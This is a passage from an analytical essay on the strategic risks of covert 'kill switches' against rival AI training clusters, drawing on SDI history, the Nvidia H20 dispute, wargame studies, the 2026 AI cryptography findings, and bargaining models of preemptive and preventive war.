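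The Soviet leadership responded anyway, approving two large packages of research on 15 July 1985, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed its own layered defence, but did not commit to deploying anything. Podvig traces the decision largely to the defence ministries, which used SDI to win money and priority for projects that mostly existed already. Officials who feared that missile defences would be destabilising had no alternative plan to offer.

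The best-known of these projects was Skif, a laser-armed spacecraft Soviet designers had been working on since 1976. Under the 1985 decision, they had to fly one as early as 1986, even if only a mock-up. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment in May 1987, but a software error in the guidance system kept the craft from reaching orbit. Work on the next one had stopped by September because the leadership now thought weapons in space would hinder an arms agreement.

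By then Soviet planners had found a cheaper response. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield, and by July 1987 it had detailed programmes. Engineers proposed missiles whose engines would burn out sooner, leaving less time to hit them, and missiles that would spin so that a laser could not heat one spot. They studied a version of the heavy SS-18 with eight second stages, to give the defence many targets early in the flight. Other teams worked on destroying the shield's satellites.

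Most of this relied on proven technology and was relatively inexpensive. The Soviet government never put the missile countermeasures into service, but kept them as contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially to the Soviet Union's military burden.

This looks much like the hedge in the example. Moscow doubted the shield would work but prepared for it anyway, keeping the cost low, and Podvig describes no plan to attack while the American programme was still research. It is less clear how much of the hedge SDI caused. Podvig has no direct evidence that SDI explains even why work on Skif sped up. New American missiles in Europe, and talk in Washington of abandoning the SALT II limits on nuclear forces, were pushing Moscow in the same direction.

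The dates of another Soviet decision suggest that governments do take a weapon less seriously when it is only a plan. In November 1984 the US Air Force carried out its second test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, called Kontakt. By contrast, it approved its large packages on missile defence more than two years after Reagan's speech proposing a shield. This is only one comparison, and the Soviets may have moved faster on Kontakt because a plane-launched rocket is simpler to copy than a shield in space.

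SDI, the planned American missile shield, did more damage to diplomacy than to budgets. At Reykjavik the Soviet side offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when the Americans refused to limit SDI. Both sides' belief in the shield helped produce that result. The Soviet delegation would not cut its missiles while a defence against them remained possible, and the Americans valued a shield that did not exist more than the cuts they could have had. Soviet planners also overrated their own defences. They were optimistic when they started in 1985, but two years later the military expected the same systems to play a much smaller role.

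Podvig's documents do not fit well with the view of Reagan's admirers that SDI drove Soviet leaders to make concessions by convincing them that they could not afford another technological race. Moscow did not change its main positions before it returned to the arms talks, and Podvig finds no sign that it ever considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI. It dropped its objections in 1987, when cheap countermeasures had given it the confidence to go ahead with reductions. Those countermeasures seem to have reassured Moscow, even though nobody there could be certain that the shield would fail.

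Alarm over a kill switch may not end so calmly. Americans argued about SDI in public, Soviet scientists studied it with American colleagues, and Moscow had four years to assess it. A government that finds unfamiliar code in a training cluster has no open debate to draw on and may think it has only months. Podvig argues that Soviet restraint also depended on the disarmament talks, without which the two countries would have entered a new round of the arms race whether or not the American technology worked. Some of the Soviet projects also outlasted SDI. In 1990 the Soviet military tested a gliding warhead that its designers had promoted as a way around SDI, and in 2004 Russia tested it again and presented it as an answer to a later American defence.

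### China and the Nvidia H20

China's dispute with Nvidia began over a switch that may never have existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator said that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry "tracking and positioning" functions. It added that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. The statement, which Geopolitechs translates in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentions no test in which Chinese engineers found such a function in an H20.

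Nvidia immediately denied the charge. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that the company's chips have no "backdoors" through which anyone could remotely reach or control them. Sun reports in *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips* (2025) that the company rejected the accusation again the following week, this time in response to talk of hardware "kill switches". Outsiders cannot fully confirm such a denial, because a customer cannot tell whether a function is absent or just well hidden.

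The lawmakers' main proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025 and is aimed at smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software or hardware, such as a chip that answers signals used to check its location, but periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would also count.

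Knowing where a chip is does not give anyone the power to turn it off. Still, a Chinese buyer might see a chip that must respond to an American signal as a step towards one that shuts down on an American command, which a later Congress could require. The regulator's claim that the tracking technology was ready also had some support. According to a November 2026 Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible.

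The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House committee had approved it by voice vote in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, Political Wire noted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within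 days. The Swedish site Techkoll, in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the package.

In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20. If fear of remote shutdown was the reason, then a switch that nobody has shown to exist cost Nvidia sales and took American chips out of Chinese data centres. But China had wanted to replace foreign chips long before the summons. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015.

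The timing of the summons fits either explanation. Chen points out in *For Nvidia* (2025) that it came two weeks after the Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales and a few days after trade talks in Stockholm. A government would have good reason to act just as American chips were about to return if it wanted to protect its chipmakers or gain bargaining leverage, but also if it had read the new tracking proposals and worried about what the chips might contain.

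American export policy offers another explanation for China's turn from American chips. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July. This showed Chinese companies that the American government could cut off their next order, which is reason enough to look for a domestic supplier even without suspecting hidden circuits. Export controls would exist whether or not anyone tried to build a kill switch, so the critics cannot blame the attempt for this part of China's turn.

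Chinese officials have since complained about American chip policy mostly as a matter of trade. When Washington required licences for advanced chips going to companies in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). On 9 December another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to Congress using the defence bill to politicise and weaponise trade and technology, as Sputnik reported in *中国外交部：坚决反对美国防授权法案夹带涉华消极内容* (2026). Neither is reported to have mentioned remote shutdown. That would mean more if reporters had asked about it, but the question to Mao was about the bill's other two chip measures, which cover exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

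On this evidence, industrial policy and export controls probably explain most of China's turn, and suspicion gave the government a respectable public reason for it. Chinese AI developers have to use weaker chips, but the state gets the domestic industry it wanted, so Beijing loses little by hedging, and even a very small *p* would justify it. The case shows that a state will act publicly against a switch on the basis of a foreign bill and some experts' remarks, but it remains unclear how frightened the Chinese government was.

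### A proposal to rehearse intervention

A think tank report alarmed Chinese commentators in the late summer of 2026, although no device was involved. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which had proposed licensed chips two years earlier, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August. Its author, Jacob Stokes, had worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

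Much of the report is cautious. Stokes argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. His nine recommendations include diplomatic channels with China on AI and a better way of tracking progress towards AGI. Two others are more aggressive. He says American officials should hold an exercise to work out in what circumstances, and how, they would try to keep China from reaching AGI, and should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

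Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation. He adds that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Wilkins quotes both passages in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). A builder that shared Stokes's view of cyberattacks could be tempted to use a switch it had never tested, because a failed attempt would seem to carry little risk.

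At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking such extreme measures. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that his options included preventive strikes on data centres before China had developed AGI. Stokes conceded that strikes could draw the United States and China into full-scale war, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒. An American critic, William Hartung of the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later.

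In this case a Chinese planner would have little doubt that the weapon would work. Conventional missiles can destroy a building, and Iran had bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. The uncertain part of *p* is whether Washington would ever order a strike. Stokes's exercise is meant to help officials decide that, and a rival could take the rehearsal as a sign that they might order one.

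The fiercest Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. According to 愛傳媒, Hu argued on 5 September that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against the American homeland. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear forces. Hu took Stokes seriously partly because Stokes had worked in government, and said he wanted to deter a war by making its consequences clear.

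The war Hu describes would begin only if America actually attacked. He did not propose that China strike first just because Americans were discussing an attack. He did want China to strengthen its nuclear arsenal straight away, which is a hedge, though a more dangerous one than installing backup generators. 观察者网 was also angry, but it told its readers that a think tank's report is not a decision of the American government. It complained that open talk of bombing data centres would poison the atmosphere.

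Neither Hu nor a news site speaks for the Chinese state. No official Chinese response to the report is known, and diplomacy continued. As 愛傳媒 notes, the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, and Washington announced a regular AI dialogue after the two presidents met later that month.

Beijing's official silence about a think tank's proposal does not show that it would stay as calm about a government programme. Stokes has no means of carrying out an attack, so Chinese ministries could leave the reply to columnists. If the Pentagon took his advice and began collecting intelligence on which buildings to strike, and China found out, its general staff would have to plan for those strikes even if the Pentagon had decided never to order them.

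## What happens when the capability is kept secret

The Pentagon might keep a kill switch secret in the hope of not alarming China. If Beijing never learned of the switch, it would have no reason to buy generators or add warheads in response, but the switch could not deter it either. Secrecy would also mean that only a small circle of officials could question whether the switch works.

### Why the builder cannot prove that it has a switch

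Some weapons remain effective after the enemy has seen them. In November 1988 the Pentagon published a photograph of the F-117, a stealth aircraft that had been flying in secret since 1981, and the picture did not help Soviet radar operators detect it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how a government can gain an advantage by deliberately revealing new weapons, using the F-117 and the B-2 bomber as examples.

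Cyber weapons are much harder to demonstrate. Suppose American hackers have found a flaw in the software that runs the cooling pumps of a Chinese training cluster. If Washington says only that it can stop the cluster, Beijing may think it is bluffing. If Washington mentions the pumps, Chinese engineers will replace the software and end the threat. Stopping one pump for a minute would be convincing, but it would also show the engineers where to look. The disclosure problem is that the builder cannot prove it has the capability without risking its loss, but a capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, quotes the film *Dr. Strangelove* on how a doomsday machine is useless as a deterrent if its owner keeps it secret.

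States do sometimes reveal such capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study the choice in long peacetime rivalries and conclude that a state is more likely to signal a secret capability when the capability can be duplicated, and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. A simple condition expresses the trade-off. Let *V* be the value of the capability in a war, *q* the probability that the target neutralises it after hearing of it, *r* the share of the loss that the builder could make good by other means, and *D* the political gain from revealing it. The builder gains by revealing it when

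*D* > *q*(1 − *r*)*V*.

In these examples, *V* is always 100. For an implant that took years to place, *q* might be 0.9 and *r* 0.1, so the builder should stay silent unless it expects to gain more than 81. For a stock of cruise missiles, with *q* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.8, the threshold is 2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why governments parade missiles and hide implants. A flaw built into the chips would fall between the two. The buyer could not patch the silicon and might need years to replace 100,000 processors, so the builder could risk hinting at the flaw, although the hint would lose the chipmaker its foreign customers.

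In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss another risk, the spread of technology. A rival that learns a certain kind of attack is possible knows that searching for it is worth the money.

The builder may also decide under pressure to reveal the switch. According to Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The target could then first hear of the switch from the builder, when it is least able to check the claim.

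### A confident builder and an unsuspecting target

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that people routinely exaggerate cyberwar as a weapon of mass destruction, and that cyber operations usually add to a state's other forces and do little alone. The one dangerous exception it identifies is a nuclear crisis in which one side has hacked the other's nuclear weapons or their command systems. According to an MIT summary of the paper, nuclear deterrence relies on states displaying their power, whereas cyber warfare relies on deception and surprise. A state that has secretly disabled its rival's weapons is bargaining with a rival that still thinks they work.

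A secret kill switch can make bargaining fail. Suppose its builder and its target dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the builder would win half the time, the builder will accept any deal that gives it at least 40 and the target will concede up to 60, so anything between 40 and 60 is acceptable to both. Now suppose the builder has secretly implanted the switch and believes it would win 80% of the time. It insists on at least 70, while the target, unaware of the switch, still refuses to concede more than 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. The builder could explain why it is demanding more, but the target would then look for the implant and remove it, and the odds would return to even.

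Bargaining fails in the same way if the switch doesn't work but its builder believes it does, because the builder still insists on 70.

Secrecy also leads the target to underrate the danger, so it pushes harder in the dispute than it would if it knew what the builder had, and it leaves its training cluster poorly guarded. If its engineers then find the implant during a confrontation over Taiwan, they cannot tell how many more there are, and cooling failures they blamed on bad luck months earlier now look like rehearsals. The government has to decide what the code means while it is also deciding whether to move its fleet. In a quieter year, it would have had time to clean the network and complain, much as American agencies did over Volt Typhoon.

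### The Hacking Nuclear Stability wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested which state behaves more dangerously, the one with the cyber weapon or the one exposed to it. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

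Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which is as strong as its nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and then answered survey questions.

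The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. An exploit was a way into the rival's nuclear command system that would probably work and would stop the rival from launching for an unknown length of time. Teams with a vulnerability learned that Other State held the same kind of exploit against them.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis |
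|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | None given |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | None given |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 81% of teams went on alert, including almost 90% of those with an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert. Many of their members said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons because they were no longer sure their own would launch.

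The teams with an exploit were much bolder. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote of destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on the cyber exploit, including 19 that combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players often described the exploit as less escalatory because it was covert. Their instructions presented the exploit and the vulnerability as equally uncertain, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis.

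Teams held back when they knew their rival had the same weapon, but only while the stakes were fairly low. In the first crisis, 45% of the teams that had only an exploit used it, while teams that were also vulnerable used theirs at about half that rate. By the second crisis, the difference had disappeared.

Because they were vulnerable, some teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or handed the decision to automatic systems, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to answer a successful attack on the command system with nuclear weapons, even if no nuclear attack had taken place.

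The most striking result, nuclear use, appeared in only 9% of the plans for the second crisis, which is about ten teams at most. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether even an extreme cyber weapon would change behaviour. No live opponent responded to the teams' moves. The evidence on overconfidence is stronger than that on nuclear use, because overconfidence appears in the choices of most of the exploit teams and in the plans of teams that invented an exploit for themselves.

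### From nuclear command to data centres

A builder with a secret switch is in much the same position as an exploit-only team. Its officials believe they have a covert tool that may not last, and the wargame suggests they would overrate it and use it. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, and frontier AI training is also extremely centralised.

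Teams that disabled the rival's nuclear command thought they had protected themselves from retaliation, which made conventional attacks look safer. Halting a training run, however, gives no such protection, because China could lose every AI data centre it has and still launch its missiles. An American president with an AI switch should therefore feel less free than the players did to follow its use with air strikes.

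A state that discovers an implant in its AI cluster would also lack one reason for restraint, because it would still trust its nuclear arsenal. Vulnerable teams held back partly because they doubted their own nuclear weapons. The caution of the vulnerability-only teams may therefore not carry over to AI at all, unless the armed forces have come to depend on the same data centres.

The wargame also did not test a late discovery. The vulnerable teams learned of their weakness in a calm briefing before they made a plan. Until it finds the code, an unsuspecting target is more like the teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability. A sudden discovery would plausibly be worse than an early one, but this idea rests on reasoning about time and confusion, not on the experiment.

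Another set of games gives a reason to expect a milder reaction. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games for players with at least ten years of national security experience and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI in its security institutions. The CSIS report *Algorithmic Stability* found that the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. This is compatible with the earlier result, because these players were judging how much AI a rival used and had no way to turn it off. Still, officials in a real crisis may care less about AI than the strategists who write about it.

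### Knowing when to use it

A switch meant to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead has to be used at the right time, and its builder may not recognise that time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument against MAIM, a scheme to deter bids for AI dominance with sabotage, but it also applies to a secret switch.

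Spies can count chips and data centres fairly well, but Arnold argues that progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less than its American competitors and needed far less infrastructure. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

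A laboratory could also make a breakthrough and put it to use before foreign analysts understood what had happened. Those analysts have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. Better spying would help, but Arnold points out that an agent close enough to judge a rival's progress is close enough to steal its methods, so more intensive spying itself raises tension. The rival can spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

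Either kind of error could be disastrous. If American analysts miss a real breakthrough, the United States won't use the switch and China will get superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. If Chinese companies stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service and the analysts mistake this for a final push to build superintelligence, the United States will attack over a threat that doesn't exist.

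False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any given month there is a 2% chance that China is close to a decisive breakthrough. American intelligence would notice it 80% of the time, and would wrongly report one in 5% of the other months. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25.

Three alarms in four would be false, even though the intelligence service in this example is rather good.

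Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. If China knew that a build-up of chips might trigger sabotage, it could explain the purchase or invite someone to inspect the site, but it has no reason to do so if it doesn't know about the switch. Secrecy also forces the builder to maintain its access for years, since it cannot predict when it will need the switch. A routine software update might cut off that access, and checking whether it still works risks exposing it.

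Arnold may overstate how scattered the work is. The largest training runs still happen at a few enormous sites, and he concedes that Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. But the builder of a kill switch needs to know what a laboratory can do now, and published models lag behind that.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

An episode in late 2026 tested both secrecy and observation. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

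These findings came from companies testing their own models' code-breaking ability, not from a weapons programme. The companies run such tests to learn what the models can do before releasing them and to give defenders time to act. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. But a method of breaking codes is valuable to any intelligence service. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some American intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

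The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, heard about the weaknesses well before the Chinese government did. That is uncomfortable for Beijing, because Chinese officials cannot know whether the agency used the interval to read Chinese messages. Nothing in the public record suggests that it did, but the agency could hardly prove that it had not. The agency is also considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant code-breaking discovery, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

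AI research will produce secret capabilities that frighten other states whether or not anybody tries to build a kill switch, so the world without such an attempt is more dangerous than critics may assume, and the attempt adds less to the danger. But a model that can find flaws in widely used ciphers may also find flaws in a data centre's software. A government with such a model would struggle to convince its rivals that it has no switch, even if it has no programme to build one.

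The episode also supports Arnold's point about observation. The important progress happened inside unreleased models, and counting chips or cooling towers would not have revealed it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Those attacks affected no system in use. The later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies withheld the methods. Rivals may therefore learn less about the discoveries that matter most to them than about others.

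The December announcement came close to solving the disclosure problem, because it made a capability believable without revealing how it worked. It was believable partly because Anthropic and OpenAI took an expensive step that outsiders can watch, bringing forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The builder of a kill switch could do the same only if its own data centres shared the flaw and it repaired them visibly, but the target could then learn from the repair what to fix.

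People also read more into the news than it contained. On 2 December, three American agencies had said that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Elon Musk nevertheless wrote that older protocols were no longer secure, and the price of bitcoin fell (Segal, *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). General staffs have their own cryptographers, so they may not react as investors and social media users did. China's state broadcaster reported the warning within two days (CGTN, 2026, *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*), but that is not evidence that Chinese officials were afraid.

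### How well such secrets keep

Defenders of a covert programme are right that a kill switch kept perfectly secret would alarm no rivals. Critics therefore have to show that such secrets tend to come out, or that they do harm while they last.

The cryptographic findings stayed secret for only a few months. VandeHei dates the private talks between the government and the laboratories to the summer. In the autumn, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, employees dropped vague hints on social media and outside researchers claimed to have seen the results. On 30 November, two days before the government's first public statement, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* revealed an internal order from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer.

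Other AI secrets also came out in 2026. In the spring, Fortune obtained a draft in which Anthropic described the hacking ability of its unreleased Mythos model, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In June, an anonymous official disclosed that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems during a test with the intelligence agencies, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

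AI companies probably leak more than military hacking units such as Volt Typhoon, which stayed hidden in some American networks for years. But intelligence agencies also lose secrets through defectors, thieves and their own errors. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, became public in 2010 after it had spread beyond its target.

Nobody can calculate how often such programmes leak, because the ones that never leaked can't be counted. But if a programme had a 10% chance of being exposed each year, it would have a 59% chance of staying secret for five years and a 35% chance of staying secret for ten. At 20% a year, those chances would fall to 33% and 11%. A switch that has to wait for an unpredictable breakthrough needs to stay secret for the full ten years.

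The target can also learn about a secret capability without the builder knowing. In the 1980s the United States had a secret project called Canopy Wing, which aimed to cut the Soviet high command off from its forces in a war. James Hall, an American soldier who worked in signals intelligence, sold the plans to East Germany. Markus Wolf, then the head of East German foreign intelligence, later wrote that the Soviets had used them to prepare countermeasures. The Americans did not arrest Hall until 1988, and before then their planners could have gone into a crisis trusting a capability that Moscow had already weakened.

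Moscow did not attack when it learned of Canopy Wing, and other capabilities exposed in peacetime may often provoke no attack either. Joshua Rovner argued that states use cyber capabilities in public and suffer little for it. Buchanan disputed this in his reply. Even if Rovner is right about ordinary hacking, an implant that threatens a project a government has staked its future on might provoke a harsher response.

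The objection is strongest for a small programme that fails early. If a dozen American engineers spend a year on a replica of a Chinese cluster, plant nothing abroad and give up, China will probably never hear of it, and the Americans will have no false confidence to act on. A programme that employs hundreds of people and keeps code in foreign networks for years is much more likely to be discovered. Until it is, its owners may behave like the exploit-only teams.

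## Whether fear of the switch leads states to strike first

When Moscow learned of Canopy Wing, it took countermeasures and apparently went no further. But critics of kill switches expect that some targets would attack before the switch was ready, and that some builders would use it early.

### What a frightened target could attack

A target could attack the switch, the builder's own AI, or the military forces that protect both. The switch is hard to hit. Much of an implant sits in the target's own network, and Chinese engineers who delete it there are not attacking anyone. The builder holds the rest: the servers that would send the command, the operators' computers, and the replica on which they rehearse. Chinese hackers might wipe these machines, but the Americans would probably have copies of the code and could start again. If the switch consists of missiles, China would have to find and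 hit submarines, bombers and launchers spread across the Pacific, which means fighting the American armed forces.

A Chinese government that was losing the AI race might want to wreck American data centres even though this would not make its own any safer. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He compares the losing state to a chess player who is glad to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If America threatened only equal sabotage in return, a China that was behind might accept the exchange.

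The builder may also be tempted to strike first, because an implant is useful only until someone deletes it. If engineers in Shanghai begin a routine security audit during a confrontation over Taiwan, they may unknowingly force American officials to either use the implant in a dispute that might still end peacefully or risk losing it. In the cyber wargame, most teams that had an exploit used it once the crisis became serious.

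### Shooting because the other side might shoot

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described how fear alone can start a fight. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

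A kill switch might make a state more willing to strike first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state loses 30 units by striking first, counting the fighting that follows and the blame for starting it, and 100 units by being struck. As in the earlier crisis example, it strikes if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 30%. If a switch aimed at its AI raises the loss from being struck to 300 units, that threshold falls to 10%.

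The simple threshold leaves out Schelling's main point, that each side also worries about the other's fear. Suppose each state knows only that the other would lose between 10 and 50 by striking first, with every value equally likely. Each initially believes there is an 8% chance that the other will attack.

Without the switch, a state that sees an 8% chance of its rival striking would strike first only if it stood to lose less than 8 by doing so. No state's loss from striking is that low. Each side can work this out, so the suspicion fades. With the switch, a state would strike if its loss were below 24, as it is for 35% of possible states. Each side should therefore raise its estimate from 8% to 35%. At 35%, a state would strike if its loss were anything up to 105, which covers every possible state. The initial 8% suspicion would not lead a state with the average loss of 30 to strike, but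 after these two steps each side is certain that the other will.

Real leaders do not reason this mechanically, and they can talk to each other. The example also assumes that the state that strikes first escapes being struck, which is doubtful because the target of a kill switch can rarely be sure it has found every copy. If a first strike had only a 50% chance of removing the switch, and the builder then used whatever survived, the expected loss from striking would be 30 + 0.5 × 300 = 180. The target would need to think an attack more than 60% likely before it struck. Even with a 90% chance of removing the switch, the threshold would be 20%, twice the figure for a perfect strike.

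Smaller first-strike advantages can still make a peaceful deal harder to reach. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War* explains that the advantage of going first rarely outweighs the costs of war, but it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. In the earlier dispute over something worth 100, two evenly matched states would each lose 10 by fighting, so each insisted on at least 40. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, each insists on at least 48, which leaves only splits between 48 and 52. An advantage of more than 10 points would leave no split that both would accept. A switch that adds a modest advantage would therefore make a war over Taiwan somewhat more likely, but would not be the reason for it.

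### Attacking before the odds get worse

Preventive war needs a different explanation from mutual fear. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain could leave both better off. He attributed preventive war to a commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. He thought it was not enough to point to the lack of a world government, or to mention "preventive" considerations without explaining why the states could not settle.

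Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and that each side loses 10 by fighting. The target would win a war half the time today, but only 20% of the time once the builder's switch is ready. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the target now and 20 − 10 = 10 later. Once the switch is ready, the builder can offer the target as little as 10, because the target could do no better by fighting. Anticipating this, the target attacks now unless it trusts the builder to leave it at least 40.

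The builder would gladly make that promise, because conceding 40 would leave it with 60, whereas a war today is worth only 40 to it. But once it has the switch it could take 90, and no court could enforce the promise. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found that several other explanations of war also rest on a large, rapid shift in power that makes promises unreliable. The builder might avoid this problem by first giving the target something worth 30 that it could not take back. The target would then expect 40 in all and have no reason to attack.

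War is less likely if the target doubts that the switch would work. Suppose the builder would demand less, leaving the target a share equal to its chance of winning a war. The target would then get 20 if the switch worked and 50 if it failed. If it gave the switch one chance in four of working, it would expect 42.5 from waiting, which is better than the 40 it could get by fighting. A switch that does not work could therefore lead the target to start a preventive war, but only if the target put the chance of it working above one in three.

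The losses from war matter even more. If fighting inflicted losses of 60 on each side, a war today would be worth −10 to the target. Surrendering the entire prize would leave it with 0, so it would wait however good the switch looked.

The model also assumes that the target knows when the switch will be ready. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), observes that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, most clearly when a state acquires nuclear weapons. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it started up, but an implant has no comparable start date. A target might therefore put off deciding whether to strike, or it might conclude that it is already too late to do so.

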